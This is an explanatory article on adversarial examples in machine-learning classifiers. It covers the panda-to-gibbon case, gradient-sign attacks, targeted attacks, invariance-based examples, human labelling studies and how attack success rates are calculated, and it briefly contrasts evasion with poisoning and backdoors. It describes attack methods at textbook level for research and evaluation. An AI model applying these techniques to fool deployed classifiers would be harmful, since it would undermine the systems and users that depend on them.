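# Adversarial examples: inputs altered within stated limits to make a fixed model err

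## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer to it. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a neural network that names the object in a picture, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then raised or lowered every number in the image by 0.007, following a pattern they had computed from the network. The altered image looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

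GoogLeNet labeled the pattern alone "nematode" (a kind of worm), at 8.2% confidence. The pattern is not a faint gibbon laid over the panda. The budget of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, converted to GoogLeNet's number scale. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a short article on common misconceptions, Goodfellow adds that the team changed the 32-bit values that enter the network, and that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit picture in print. So the two published pandas should be the same image, value for value. The "input" in an adversarial example is the list of numbers that the model receives, which may differ from what appears on the page.

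### Scores, boundaries and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a class score for every label, usually rescaled so that the scores add up to one, and return the label with the highest score. The "confidence" in the panda figure is a score of this kind. It is not a reliable measure of the chance that the label is right, since the classifier gave a high score to the wrong label, "gibbon".

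A classifier with only two labels needs only one score. Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, reposted 2017). Such a detector computes a score g(x) for a file x and labels the file "legitimate" if the score is below zero and "malicious" otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes, and an attack has to move a file across it.

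The loss is a number that measures how bad the model's output is for a given input and its correct label. It is low when the model gives the correct label a high score. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until the loss is low across a large set of labelled examples.

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each adjustable quantity rises. The training program uses it to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input so that the loss rises. The pattern in the panda figure is the sign (plus or minus) of that gradient at each position. Computing the pattern this way is called the fast gradient sign method.

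A made-up spam filter illustrates these points. It scores an email as g = 2p − m − 0.5, where p is the number of times "prize" appears and m is the number of times "meeting" appears, and it blocks the email unless g is below zero. An email with one "prize" and no "meeting" scores 1.5. The gradient of g is (2, −1), so each added "meeting" lowers the score by one. After one addition the score is 0.5 and the filter still blocks the email; after two it is −0.5 and the email gets through. If the spammer can't delete words, an adversarial example for this email exists when the limit is two added words but not when it is one. The filter is the same in both cases, so a claim that somebody "fooled the model" means little unless the limit is stated.

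### The definition by parts

A full description of an adversarial example needs these parts:

- a fixed model f, whose parameters the attacker does not change
- a starting input x, with its true label y
- an allowed set S(x), which holds every altered version of x that the rules permit
- an intended error
- an altered input x' in S(x) on which f makes that error

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, meaning f(x') ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a label t ≠ y in advance and succeeds only if f(x') = t.

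The difference x' − x is the perturbation. Very often S(x) is the set of all x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε, where d is a distance and ε is called the budget. For the panda, d is the largest change to any single number in the image and ε is 0.007. Biggio and colleagues write the same bound as d_max and let the choice of distance depend on the application. For spam, it might be the number of words the spammer changes. They also point out that a distance is not always enough. In their malware task, the attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a PDF file, so the allowed set contains only files with something added.

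Published definitions are looser than this. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an input that someone has modified "very slightly" with the intention of making a classifier err. That conveys the idea well, but nobody can check "very slightly", so S(x) replaces it with a checkable rule. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example as a modified testing sample that induces "misclassification or misbehavior" at deployment time, and does not mention the size of the modification. This definition covers models that return something other than a label, but applying it to a particular case requires an allowed set. The untargeted condition assumes that y is still the right label for x',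 and researchers have proposed rival definitions of error for cases where that is in doubt.

Finding x' is a search problem, and there are two common ways to pose it. One fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging change inside it. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) writes this as

max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y),

where δ is the perturbation, Δ the set of permitted perturbations and L the loss. The other fixes the error and looks for the smallest change that produces it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, minimised the length of the perturbation r subject to f(x + r) = l, for a label l of their choosing, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

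The loss in the first version is a proxy for the error. A search can raise the loss considerably and still end on the correct side of the boundary, without finding an adversarial example, but an input that barely crosses the boundary satisfies the definition. Biggio and colleagues thought barely crossing it was a poor strategy for a real attacker, because the defender could undo the attack by shifting the threshold slightly, so their attack pushed the score as low as the budget allowed.

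### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

The panda attack was untargeted. Its gradient pointed away from "panda", and nobody had chosen "gibbon" as the result. Szegedy and colleagues ran targeted attacks on AlexNet, another image network. They took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and altered each one until AlexNet classified it as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065. The choice of ostrich was arbitrary. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) gives another example of an arbitrary target, using demonstration code from a commercial software package. The only significant edit to the code was to replace the target "great white shark" with "cabbage butterfly", and the attack then made the network SqueezeNet classify an image of a golden retriever as a cabbage butterfly.

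Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but the reverse is not always true, so the success rate for one kind is a poor guide to the rate for the other. With only two labels, as in malware detection, the two conditions are the same.

The word "targeted" has a second meaning in the older security literature. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) use it for attacks aimed at particular samples or a particular user of the system. They call an attack "error-specific" if the attacker chooses the wrong label and "error-generic" if any wrong label will do. Their terms are arguably clearer, but the usage they avoided has lasted. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, call an evasion attack targeted when the attacker selects the class.

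### Poisoning, backdoors, noise and plain mistakes

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. An evasion attack happens at deployment, when the model has finished training and the attacker controls only the input. Evasion attacks produce adversarial examples. In a poisoning attack, the adversary damages the model itself by interfering with training, for instance by inserting bad examples into the training data or tampering with the parameters directly.

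Backdoors are easier to confuse with adversarial examples, because part of the attack alters the input. The attacker first poisons the model so that it responds to a trigger, such as a small square of white pixels, and later adds the trigger to an image. This second step looks just like evasion, because a small change to the image produces a wrong answer that the attacker chose. But the attacker planted the weakness that makes a backdoor work, whereas GoogLeNet misclassified the altered panda image without a planted trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

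Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise caused far fewer errors than crafted changes on images of handwritten digits. In a small network with two hidden layers, crafted changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a distortion of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused 5%. When they added so much noise that a person could hardly read the digits, about half of the answers were still correct.

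Still, the line between adversarial examples and noisy inputs is not perfectly sharp. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017) reports that noisy images deceived Google's image-recognition service, and describes those images as a form of adversarial example. The definition by parts gives some support to this view, because the condition f(x') ≠ y concerns the input and not how it was produced. A misclassified noisy image therefore qualifies if the rules permit that much noise and the true label is unchanged. But noise cannot replace an attack as a test of the worst case. Sampling noise estimates how the model does on typical members of S(x), while an attack searches for the worst member. The digit experiment shows that a network can make no errors under noise and still do very badly under attack.

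Models also make ordinary mistakes, without an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. After they altered the images with a budget of 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, it got 99% wrong. For the original 1.6%, f(x) ≠ y already holds, so an attack could succeed without altering them. Investigators therefore normally start from inputs that the model classifies correctly. NIST likewise excludes plain inaccuracy from the scope of its taxonomy.

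Another group consists of inputs that belong to no class. Goodfellow mentions a network that labelled roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses with high confidence. These "fooling images" or "rubbish class examples" are real failures, but neither of the two conditions applies to them because they have no starting input and no true label among the model's classes.

### What the attacker knows

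An input that meets the definition is an adversarial example whether the attacker had the model's full source code or made a lucky guess. The attacker's knowledge affects the search for such inputs, and researchers classify attacks by it.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it, but may be able to send queries and read the replies, which may contain scores or only the final label. A gray-box attacker falls in between. They concede that the white-box assumption is very strong, but justify it as a test against the worst case. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have.

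Under a strict reading of these definitions, an attacker who has the whole model, including its parameters, but has never seen the training data counts as gray-box. Yet that attacker can compute the exact gradient with respect to the input, which is all the panda attack requires. It is therefore more practical to call any attacker who knows the model's internals white-box, regardless of what they know about the data.

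Biggio and Roli argue that papers overstate their case when they claim an attack with no knowledge of the system. The attacker at least knows what the classifier is for, and so has a fair idea of what data it was trained on. The attacker also needs some notion of which features matter. They give the example of a malware detector that analyzes programs as they run, whose output can't be changed by inserting code that never executes. For images, everyone knows that the features are the pixels.

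### Where the idea came from

In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter (one that adds up weighted features, like the toy filter above) while leaving the message readable. Biggio and Roli trace the subject to this work. Many papers date it instead to 2013 and 2014, when researchers found that deep networks misread altered photographs, but Biggio and Roli call that dating the primary misconception about the field. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) also gives 2004 as the start, and adds that researchers who have recently worked on deep networks seem unaware of the earlier research. NIST's taxonomy traces the subject back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

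Attacks before 2013 worked only on linear classifiers and some close relatives, so more complicated models might still have been able to resist them. Biggio and colleagues made that much less likely with a method that follows the gradient of any classifier whose score is differentiable. They tested it on support vector machines (a standard family of classifiers, linear and non-linear) and on neural networks. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to get a malicious file past the linear support vector machine, and that the results were the first to show that non-linear malware detectors could fail in this way too. An earlier study had reported that non-linear detectors withstood such attacks.

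Szegedy and colleagues arrived at gradient-based attacks independently in the same year, while working on image recognition, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They had expected a network that generalises well to be stable under tiny changes to its input, since a tiny change does not turn one object into another. In the networks they studied, they found, for every sample they tried, a slightly altered version that was misclassified but hard to distinguish by eye from the original. Networks that the team had trained separately, some of them on entirely different images, also misclassified a fair share of these altered versions.

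## When a changed answer is an error

The condition for an untargeted attack, f(x') ≠ y, indicates an error only if the original label y still fits the altered input. The label still fits in the panda example, because the altered image clearly shows a panda. But a larger change can turn the pictured object into a different one, and a model that changes its answer may then be right.

### Three definitions

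Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what each one compares the new answer with. Write c(x) for the true label of an input x, so that y = c(x). An altered input x' within the budget is then an adversarial example

- by prediction change, if f(x') ≠ f(x)
- by corrupted instance, if f(x') ≠ c(x)
- by error region, if f(x') ≠ c(x')

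The corrupted-instance definition treats x' as a damaged copy of x and holds that the classifier should still recover x's label, y. An error is therefore the same condition as before, f(x') ≠ y. The error region is the set of all inputs that the model gets wrong, and the attacker tries to move x into it.

Three simple cases show how the definitions differ. In the last two, the model correctly labels a picture "cat", and someone then alters the picture, within the stated limits, until people call it a dog.

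| Case | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model already labels a cat "dog", and nobody alters the picture | no | yes | yes |
| The cat becomes a dog, and the model's answer changes to "dog" | yes | yes | no |
| The cat becomes a dog, and the model's answer is still "cat" | no | no | yes |

The unaltered picture shows an ordinary mistake, which investigators normally exclude from the start. On both altered pictures, prediction change and corrupted instance count an error when the model is right and none when it is wrong. A perfect classifier always returns the true label, so no attacker can make it err and its risk by error region is zero. Diochnos and colleagues point out that the other two definitions could still assign it a large risk. They also mention a stricter hybrid, which requires both f(x') ≠ c(x) and f(x') ≠ c(x'). Under the hybrid,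 the correct answer "dog" is not an error, but neither is the wrong answer "cat".

The gap between the definitions can be large. Diochnos and colleagues computed it for a simple family of rules over strings of zeros and ones. Suppose the true answer is "yes" whenever the first two bits are both 1, but the model answers "yes" only when the first twenty bits are all 1. The model looks robust by prediction change, because changing its answer on a random string takes about ten flips on average (k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ for a model that checks k bits). It is fragile by error region, because making it wrong takes only about one. The attacker changes any 0 in the first two bits to 1, and the true answer becomes "yes" while the model still answers "no".

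Error region therefore seems to be the right definition, and Diochnos and colleagues use it by default. But applying it requires knowing c(x'), and a test set supplies only c(x), not the correct label for an image that the attack program has just made. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the definition typically not measurable because altered points usually come without labels, and adopts corrupted instance instead.

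### The argument from small changes

Researchers usually reason that a change within the budget leaves the true label as it was, so c(x') = c(x). If the model's answer for x' differs from c(x), the model is wrong.

Diochnos and colleagues use the term "truth proximity" for the assumption that altering x does not change its true label. Under this assumption, any input that meets the corrupted-instance definition is a real error. The prediction-change definition also requires that the model was right on x. If both assumptions hold, the three definitions coincide. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the definitions are nearly equivalent in practice, because accurate models are usually right on x and small changes almost always preserve the label.

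That is reasonable for a budget like the panda's. But truth proximity is a claim about how people see pictures, and it can be false at a larger budget. It also depends on the picture, since a change that doesn't affect what people see in a large photograph may turn a small digit into a different one.

### Changing the label while the answer stays put

One way to test the claim is to look for changes within the budget that alter the true label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defined invariance-based adversarial examples, in which such a change alters the true label but not the model's answer, as with the altered cat that the model still labels "cat". To distinguish the ordinary kind, where the answer changes and the true label does not, papers call it perturbation-based or sensitivity-based.

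The extreme case is a model that returns "cat" for every input. It is perfectly robust if robustness is measured only by whether a perturbation changes the prediction, but it is useless. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and a less trivial one. A digit classifier can resist small changes very well by first turning every pixel fully black or white, depending on which side of 0.5 it falls. This removes most small changes, but it can also remove the difference between a 1 and a 4 if the strokes that distinguish them are grey and fall on the same side of the threshold as the background.

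A classifier that ignores part of its input can fail in both ways. Jacobsen and colleagues show this on an artificial task in which points lie on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier has to name the sphere, but it ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates when it measures a point's distance from the centre. An attacker can move a point around the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then wrongly answers "inner". The attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by adding length only in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier still answers "inner". Perturbation attacks fail on the inner sphere and invariance attacks fail on the outer one, so testing with only one kind of attack would miss one of the failures.

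Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried this on real models in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using MNIST, a standard set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Their attack doesn't use any model. To alter an 8, for example, the program searches the training images with other labels, shifting and rotating each one slightly, until it finds the closest match, perhaps a 3. It then changes pixels in the 8 to make it more like that 3. One version changes only a few pixels. It groups the pixels that differ into clusters and changes only the clusters that matter. Another version can change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One member of the team also altered 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

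Human labels determined whether such an attack worked. Forty evaluators each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of evaluators agreed on a label other than the original. Every evaluator gave the same label on 98 of 100 unaltered images, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the results for altered images.

| Permitted change | Made by | Images that people relabelled |
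|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (26 on average in successful attacks) | program | 55% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | program | 21% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4 | program | 37% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4 | hand | 88% |

A person with an image editor could therefore change the true label of most digits at a budget of 0.4. Researchers had been reporting robustness at that budget. Binary-ABS, one of the defended models, had a robust accuracy of 60% there, meaning that it still gave the original label on 60% of test images under attack. On the images that people had relabelled, it agreed with them 8% of the time. An undefended network agreed with them 51% of the time. (A model that never changes its answer scores zero on these images by construction, so the low figure measures stubbornness more than general ability.)

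Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified model, with a more striking result. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the model's answer, and this model was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 images their program had altered at that budget, the model returned the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but agreed with the human evaluators only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label, f(x') = c(x), which is desirable only where the change leaves the correct label the same, c(x') = c(x).

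A smaller budget only partly solves the problem. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. The budget must stay below ε* to exclude inputs that deserve another answer, but it then also excludes larger, harmless changes on which a model can still fail. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Pasting a pineapple over the bird can change the picture by exactly the same Euclidean distance as adding faint random noise to all of it, so no budget measured this way can allow that noise and exclude the pineapple.

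A better distance measure would solve this, but finding one is provably as hard as classifying the inputs. If a distance always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes, anyone could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

The MNIST budget of 0.4 is more than fifty times the panda's 0.007, and Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained strongly robust models. For colour photographs, they rely on other people's findings. In one, a change of 16/255 (about 0.06) per pixel gives a cat the look of a shower curtain print. In another, changes of 25/255 reliably fool human labellers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. Those budgets are large for photographs, though not absurd. At the panda's budget, the work gives little reason to doubt that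 a changed answer is an error.

The trade-off in their title is a separate claim. They trained MNIST models on attacked images, a defence known as adversarial training, with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less the model agreed with people on the invariance examples, and even models trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. They argue that this happens because MNIST varies too little. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, even after changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a shape an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training made the models agree with people more often, though models trained with large budgets still agreed less often than the undefended model. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that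 no method was then known to improve resistance to invariance attacks while preserving resistance to ordinary ones.

### What altered images do to people

The digit experiments used changes designed to alter the true label. Ordinary attacks are aimed at the model, and whether they also affect people has to be tested. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds, each followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns. The participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had crafted the perturbations against ten networks at once, each with an added blurring layer that imitates the retina. The perturbation budget was 32 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, enough for people to notice.

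The participants made more errors on attacked photographs than on clean ones. To check that the perturbation hadn't merely spoiled the picture, the team also showed photographs with the same perturbation added upside down, and participants did better on those. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the perturbation the right way up. In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For instance, participants saw an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and could choose only "cat" or "dog". People picked the attacker's label more than half the time in all three pairs of classes.

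The effect on accuracy is modest. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the loss at about 10%. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment and estimates that errors rise by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down pattern.

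When hurried viewers call an attacked picture of a cat a dog, Elsayed and colleagues count the answer as a mistake, because people with unlimited time generally still see a cat and so the true label has not changed. This standard is sensible, but they had little evidence that their images met it. They invited readers to look at the pictures, and they surveyed 13 participants by email about one image of a spider. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people the cat and dog task without a time limit and found errors on 13.5% of attacked images, compared with 8.9% for the control. So at a budget of 32, truth proximity holds for most photographs, but perhaps not all.

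Their main experiments used smaller budgets, from 2 to 16, and let people look for as long as they liked. Each participant saw two altered versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, with 389 participants, people might be asked which of two versions of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. They tended to choose the version that the attack had altered towards the given class, even at a budget of 2. The preference was slight, at 52% of choices, where guessing gives 50%. A neural network not used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time.

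When people had to label single images, they made relatively few mistakes, even at a budget of 16. This result is less prominent but matters more for the question of error, because it shows that an attack can shift how people compare two near-identical pictures without changing what they call them. It is decent support for truth proximity on photographs of ordinary size.

Researchers also disagree about whether people can guess which wrong label a machine will give. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they can, for a wide range of images including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the agreement between people and machines to educated guesses from features such as colour, and reports that it fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answer options. Neither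 result is much evidence about c(x'), because a person may predict that the machine will answer "gibbon" while being quite sure that the picture shows a panda.

How much a small change affects human judgement depends heavily on the network it was crafted against. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), small changes crafted against ordinary networks barely affected people's judgements, while equally small ones crafted against adversarially trained networks disrupted them greatly. As models improve, the changes that still fool them are more likely to fool people too, which makes the original labels less trustworthy for measuring further progress.

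### Asking people for the new label

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, encountered this problem in a network that was then the most robust on CIFAR-10. They attacked all 10,000 test images at a budget of 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, and the network still gave the original label on 73.71%. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the other 2,629 images, marking each answer as high or low confidence. The three people also labelled the unaltered versions, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked ones.

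The team kept an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 28% of the network's supposed errors, were invalid. The team called 39% of these "deceptive" because most of the labellers gave the same wrong label as the network. These 280 or so images are real cases like the cat that became a dog. Each is an error under the corrupted-instance definition but not under the error-region definition.

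The remaining invalid images were "ambiguous" and showed nothing that people could clearly recognise. None of the three definitions handles these well. If c(x') is "no recognisable object" and the model must pick one of ten classes, every answer is wrong under the error-region definition. Tramèr and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their definition of an invariance example excludes images that people cannot label.

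Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score about 90% on the full attacked set, which suggests that a perfect score on this benchmark is the wrong goal. This estimate is an upper bound because it assumes that people would correctly label every image the network got right. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only three labellers, all from the team that built the network. The finding that a few hundred images were invalid is harder to dismiss, because the rule for keeping an image was lenient.

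The study also couldn't find invariance failures, because it checked only apparent errors. Nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images on which the network kept the original label. If some of those had also changed class, the network was wrong on them and the benchmark counted it as right.

Later human studies differ in whether they test if people notice a change or if they would change the label. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asks people whether an attack has altered each of 50 images, at budgets up to 8/255. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of attacked images, has participants rate how heavily modified 106 images look, and uses planted questions to screen out the inattentive. Both measure whether people notice a change, which they can do without revising the label. *The Impact of Scaling Training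 Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) instead tests whether people still give the original label. Six people labelled photographs covered with geometric masks, with ten classes to choose from and no time limit. The masks were plain to see, but accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty.

Even asking people directly for the label can mislead, because with ten classes, someone who can make out nothing will still guess right about one time in ten. The study design in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) therefore adds a "Cannot tell" button to the ten class buttons to separate recognition from lucky guesses.

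People also disagree with each other. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, 2026) tested 17 robust models on images optimised to make pairs of other models disagree. The models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, and participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These images are unusually contentious by design, but for images like them a vote determines c(x'). The number of errors then depends on whether the investigator requires agreement from 70% of forty evaluators or from two of four labellers.

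## Which starting inputs count

A starting input is eligible for a test if a wrong answer on its altered version would be due to the attack. Four conditions matter:

- The model labels the unaltered input correctly.
- The label in the test set is itself correct.
- In a targeted attack, the input does not already belong to the target class.
- Nobody picked the input because it was easy to attack.

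Some papers require the starting input to be one the model classifies correctly. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) defines an adversarial example as a misclassified input made by altering a correctly classified one, called the seed. But practice varies. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of papers on attacks that transfer from one model to another and found no standard framework for evaluating such attacks.

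### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Let N be the number of test inputs, and let C be the set of inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack, with |C| its size. The attack produces an altered input x' for each x in C. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define three rates, which in words are

clean accuracy = |C| / N

attack success rate = (number of inputs in C with f(x') ≠ y) / |C|

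robust accuracy = (number of inputs in C with f(x') = y) / N

and it follows that

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

If the search finds no permitted alteration that causes an error, the attack has failed on that starting input, and the model's answer to it remains correct.

Suppose two models face the same attack on the same 1,000 images.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
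| Right before the attack | 920 | 700 |
| Still right under attack | 460 | 420 |
| Attack success rate | 460/920 = 50% | 280/700 = 40% |
| Robust accuracy | 460/1,000 = 46% | 420/1,000 = 42% |
| Wrong under attack, out of all images | 540/1,000 = 54% | 580/1,000 = 58% |

B looks more robust by success rate because the attack spoils a smaller share of its right answers, but A has the higher robust accuracy, meaning it still gives more right answers under attack. Both calculations are sound. Robust accuracy matters more to someone deploying one of these models under attack, which favours A. The success rate matters more to someone studying the attack, or a training method meant to stop answers from flipping, because B's 300 mistakes before the attack are irrelevant to both. A success rate quoted alone can make a very inaccurate classifier look good. If a model gets only 10 of the 1,000 images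 right and keeps 9 under attack, the success rate is 10% and the robust accuracy is 0.9%.

The last row of the table counts A's 80 earlier errors as successes for the attack, which raises 50% to 54%. This is a perfectly good error rate under attack, but a poor measure of what the attack achieved. An "attack" that left every image alone would score 8% against A and 30% against B. (Tests of prompts that make language models misbehave need a baseline without the attack for the same reason.)

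In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, which presents the AttackBench benchmark, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) raise a related problem with curves that plot robust accuracy against the budget. With a budget of zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, so A's curve would start at 92% and B's at 70%. They conclude that the area under the curve isn't a fair way to compare models with different clean accuracy. That is right if the aim is to isolate the effect of the attack, but it seems too strict for somebody choosing between A and B.

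### What recent papers divide by

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measure attack success as a share of the answers that were correct before the attack. They attack models that answer questions about videos, altering only the soundtrack. Their strongest attack flips 96% of the correct answers on a multiple-choice test. On another test, the models reply in free text and a language model grades each reply. An attack succeeds there if the grade changes from correct to incorrect, so grading mistakes can affect which starting inputs count.

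*SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on recognizing targets in radar images, calls the same ratio the "fooling rate" but computes it for each class and then averages across classes. This can change the figure a lot. Suppose a model correctly classifies 10 images of one class and 90 of another, and the attack fools it on all 10 images of the first class and 9 of the second. The average over classes is 55%, while the rate over all 100 images is 19%.

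*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) instead divides by every test input. The classifiers in that work identify a radio transmitter from its signal, and the success rate is the share of all test signals whose altered version gets a label other than the true one. For model A, this formula would give 54%. The excess over the usual success rate is

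(1 − clean accuracy) × (1 − attack success rate),

which for A is 0.08 × 0.5, or 4 points. With a nearly perfect classifier the choice hardly matters. It matters most when both the classifier and the attack are weak, and an unimpressive attack then looks much better than it is.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, give almost the same formula, dividing by the size of a data set D. But their D contains only inputs that every system in the comparison gets right before the attack, so earlier mistakes can't count as successes. For transfer attacks, they also report the success rate on the target model divided by the success rate of an attack crafted directly on that model. If a transferred attack succeeds on 20% of inputs and a direct one on 40%, the ratio is 50%. This helps to distinguish poor transfer from a target that resists attacks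 in general.

Cinà and colleagues give another version. Their formula divides by the total number of inputs and, as printed, tests whether the model errs on the unaltered x rather than on x'. Taken literally, it would give 8% for model A however well the attack worked, as long as the changes stayed within the budget. The x is probably a misprint for x', because the next sentence describes misclassification that the attack causes.

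Sometimes investigators have the altered images but not the originals, so they can't tell which answers were right before the alteration. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* estimates the success rate in such cases by dividing the fall in accuracy by the accuracy on similar unaltered images. When the team checked this method on 36 models and 19 attacks for which they had both versions, the estimate was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, because the alteration turns some wrong answers into right ones. For example, if an attack made half of A's correct answers wrong but 30 of its 80 errors right, A's accuracy would fall from 92% to 49%, and the estimate would be (92 − 49)/92, or about 47%, instead of 50%.

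### Targeted attacks

The success rate of a targeted attack should be measured only on correctly classified inputs from outside the target class. Suppose an attack on model A aims for the label "dog". Of the 920 images that A gets right, 92 already show dogs, which leaves 828. If 207 of those end up labelled "dog", the success rate is 207/828, or 25%. Counting the 92 dogs as successes gives 299/920, or 32.5%, and by that count an attack that did nothing would score 10%. Keeping the dogs in the denominator but not counting them as successes gives 22.5%, which is too low.

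Here too, without the correctness condition, a cat that A already mistakes for a dog would count as a success. The targeted formula in the radio work counts every signal that ends up with the target label and divides by the total number of test signals, so it includes both kinds of false success unless the test set excludes those signals.

Investigators can avoid the problem by choosing the target separately for each image. Xu and colleagues used two rules: the next class in the list after the true one, and the class to which the model gives the lowest score. Neither rule can select the true class of a correctly classified image. The choice of rule affects the success rate of a targeted attack, so the rate is hard to interpret unless the rule is known. One of their attacks on MNIST digits, which changes only a small share of the pixels, succeeded on 71% of starting images when the target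 was the next class and on 48% when it was the least likely class.

Retries matter too. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) picked a random wrong class as the target and, if the attack failed, tried another class, up to five times per image. This suited their purpose of testing whether the altered image would make other models give any wrong answer, but it would badly inflate a targeted success rate. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance, five attempts would reach one of the five targets 76% of the time.

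### Wrong and missing labels

A model counts as right before the attack if its answer matches the label in the test set, but some of those labels are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% are wrong on average across ten common test sets of images, text and sound. For the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the estimate is at least 6%. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and human checkers confirmed that about half of them were errors.

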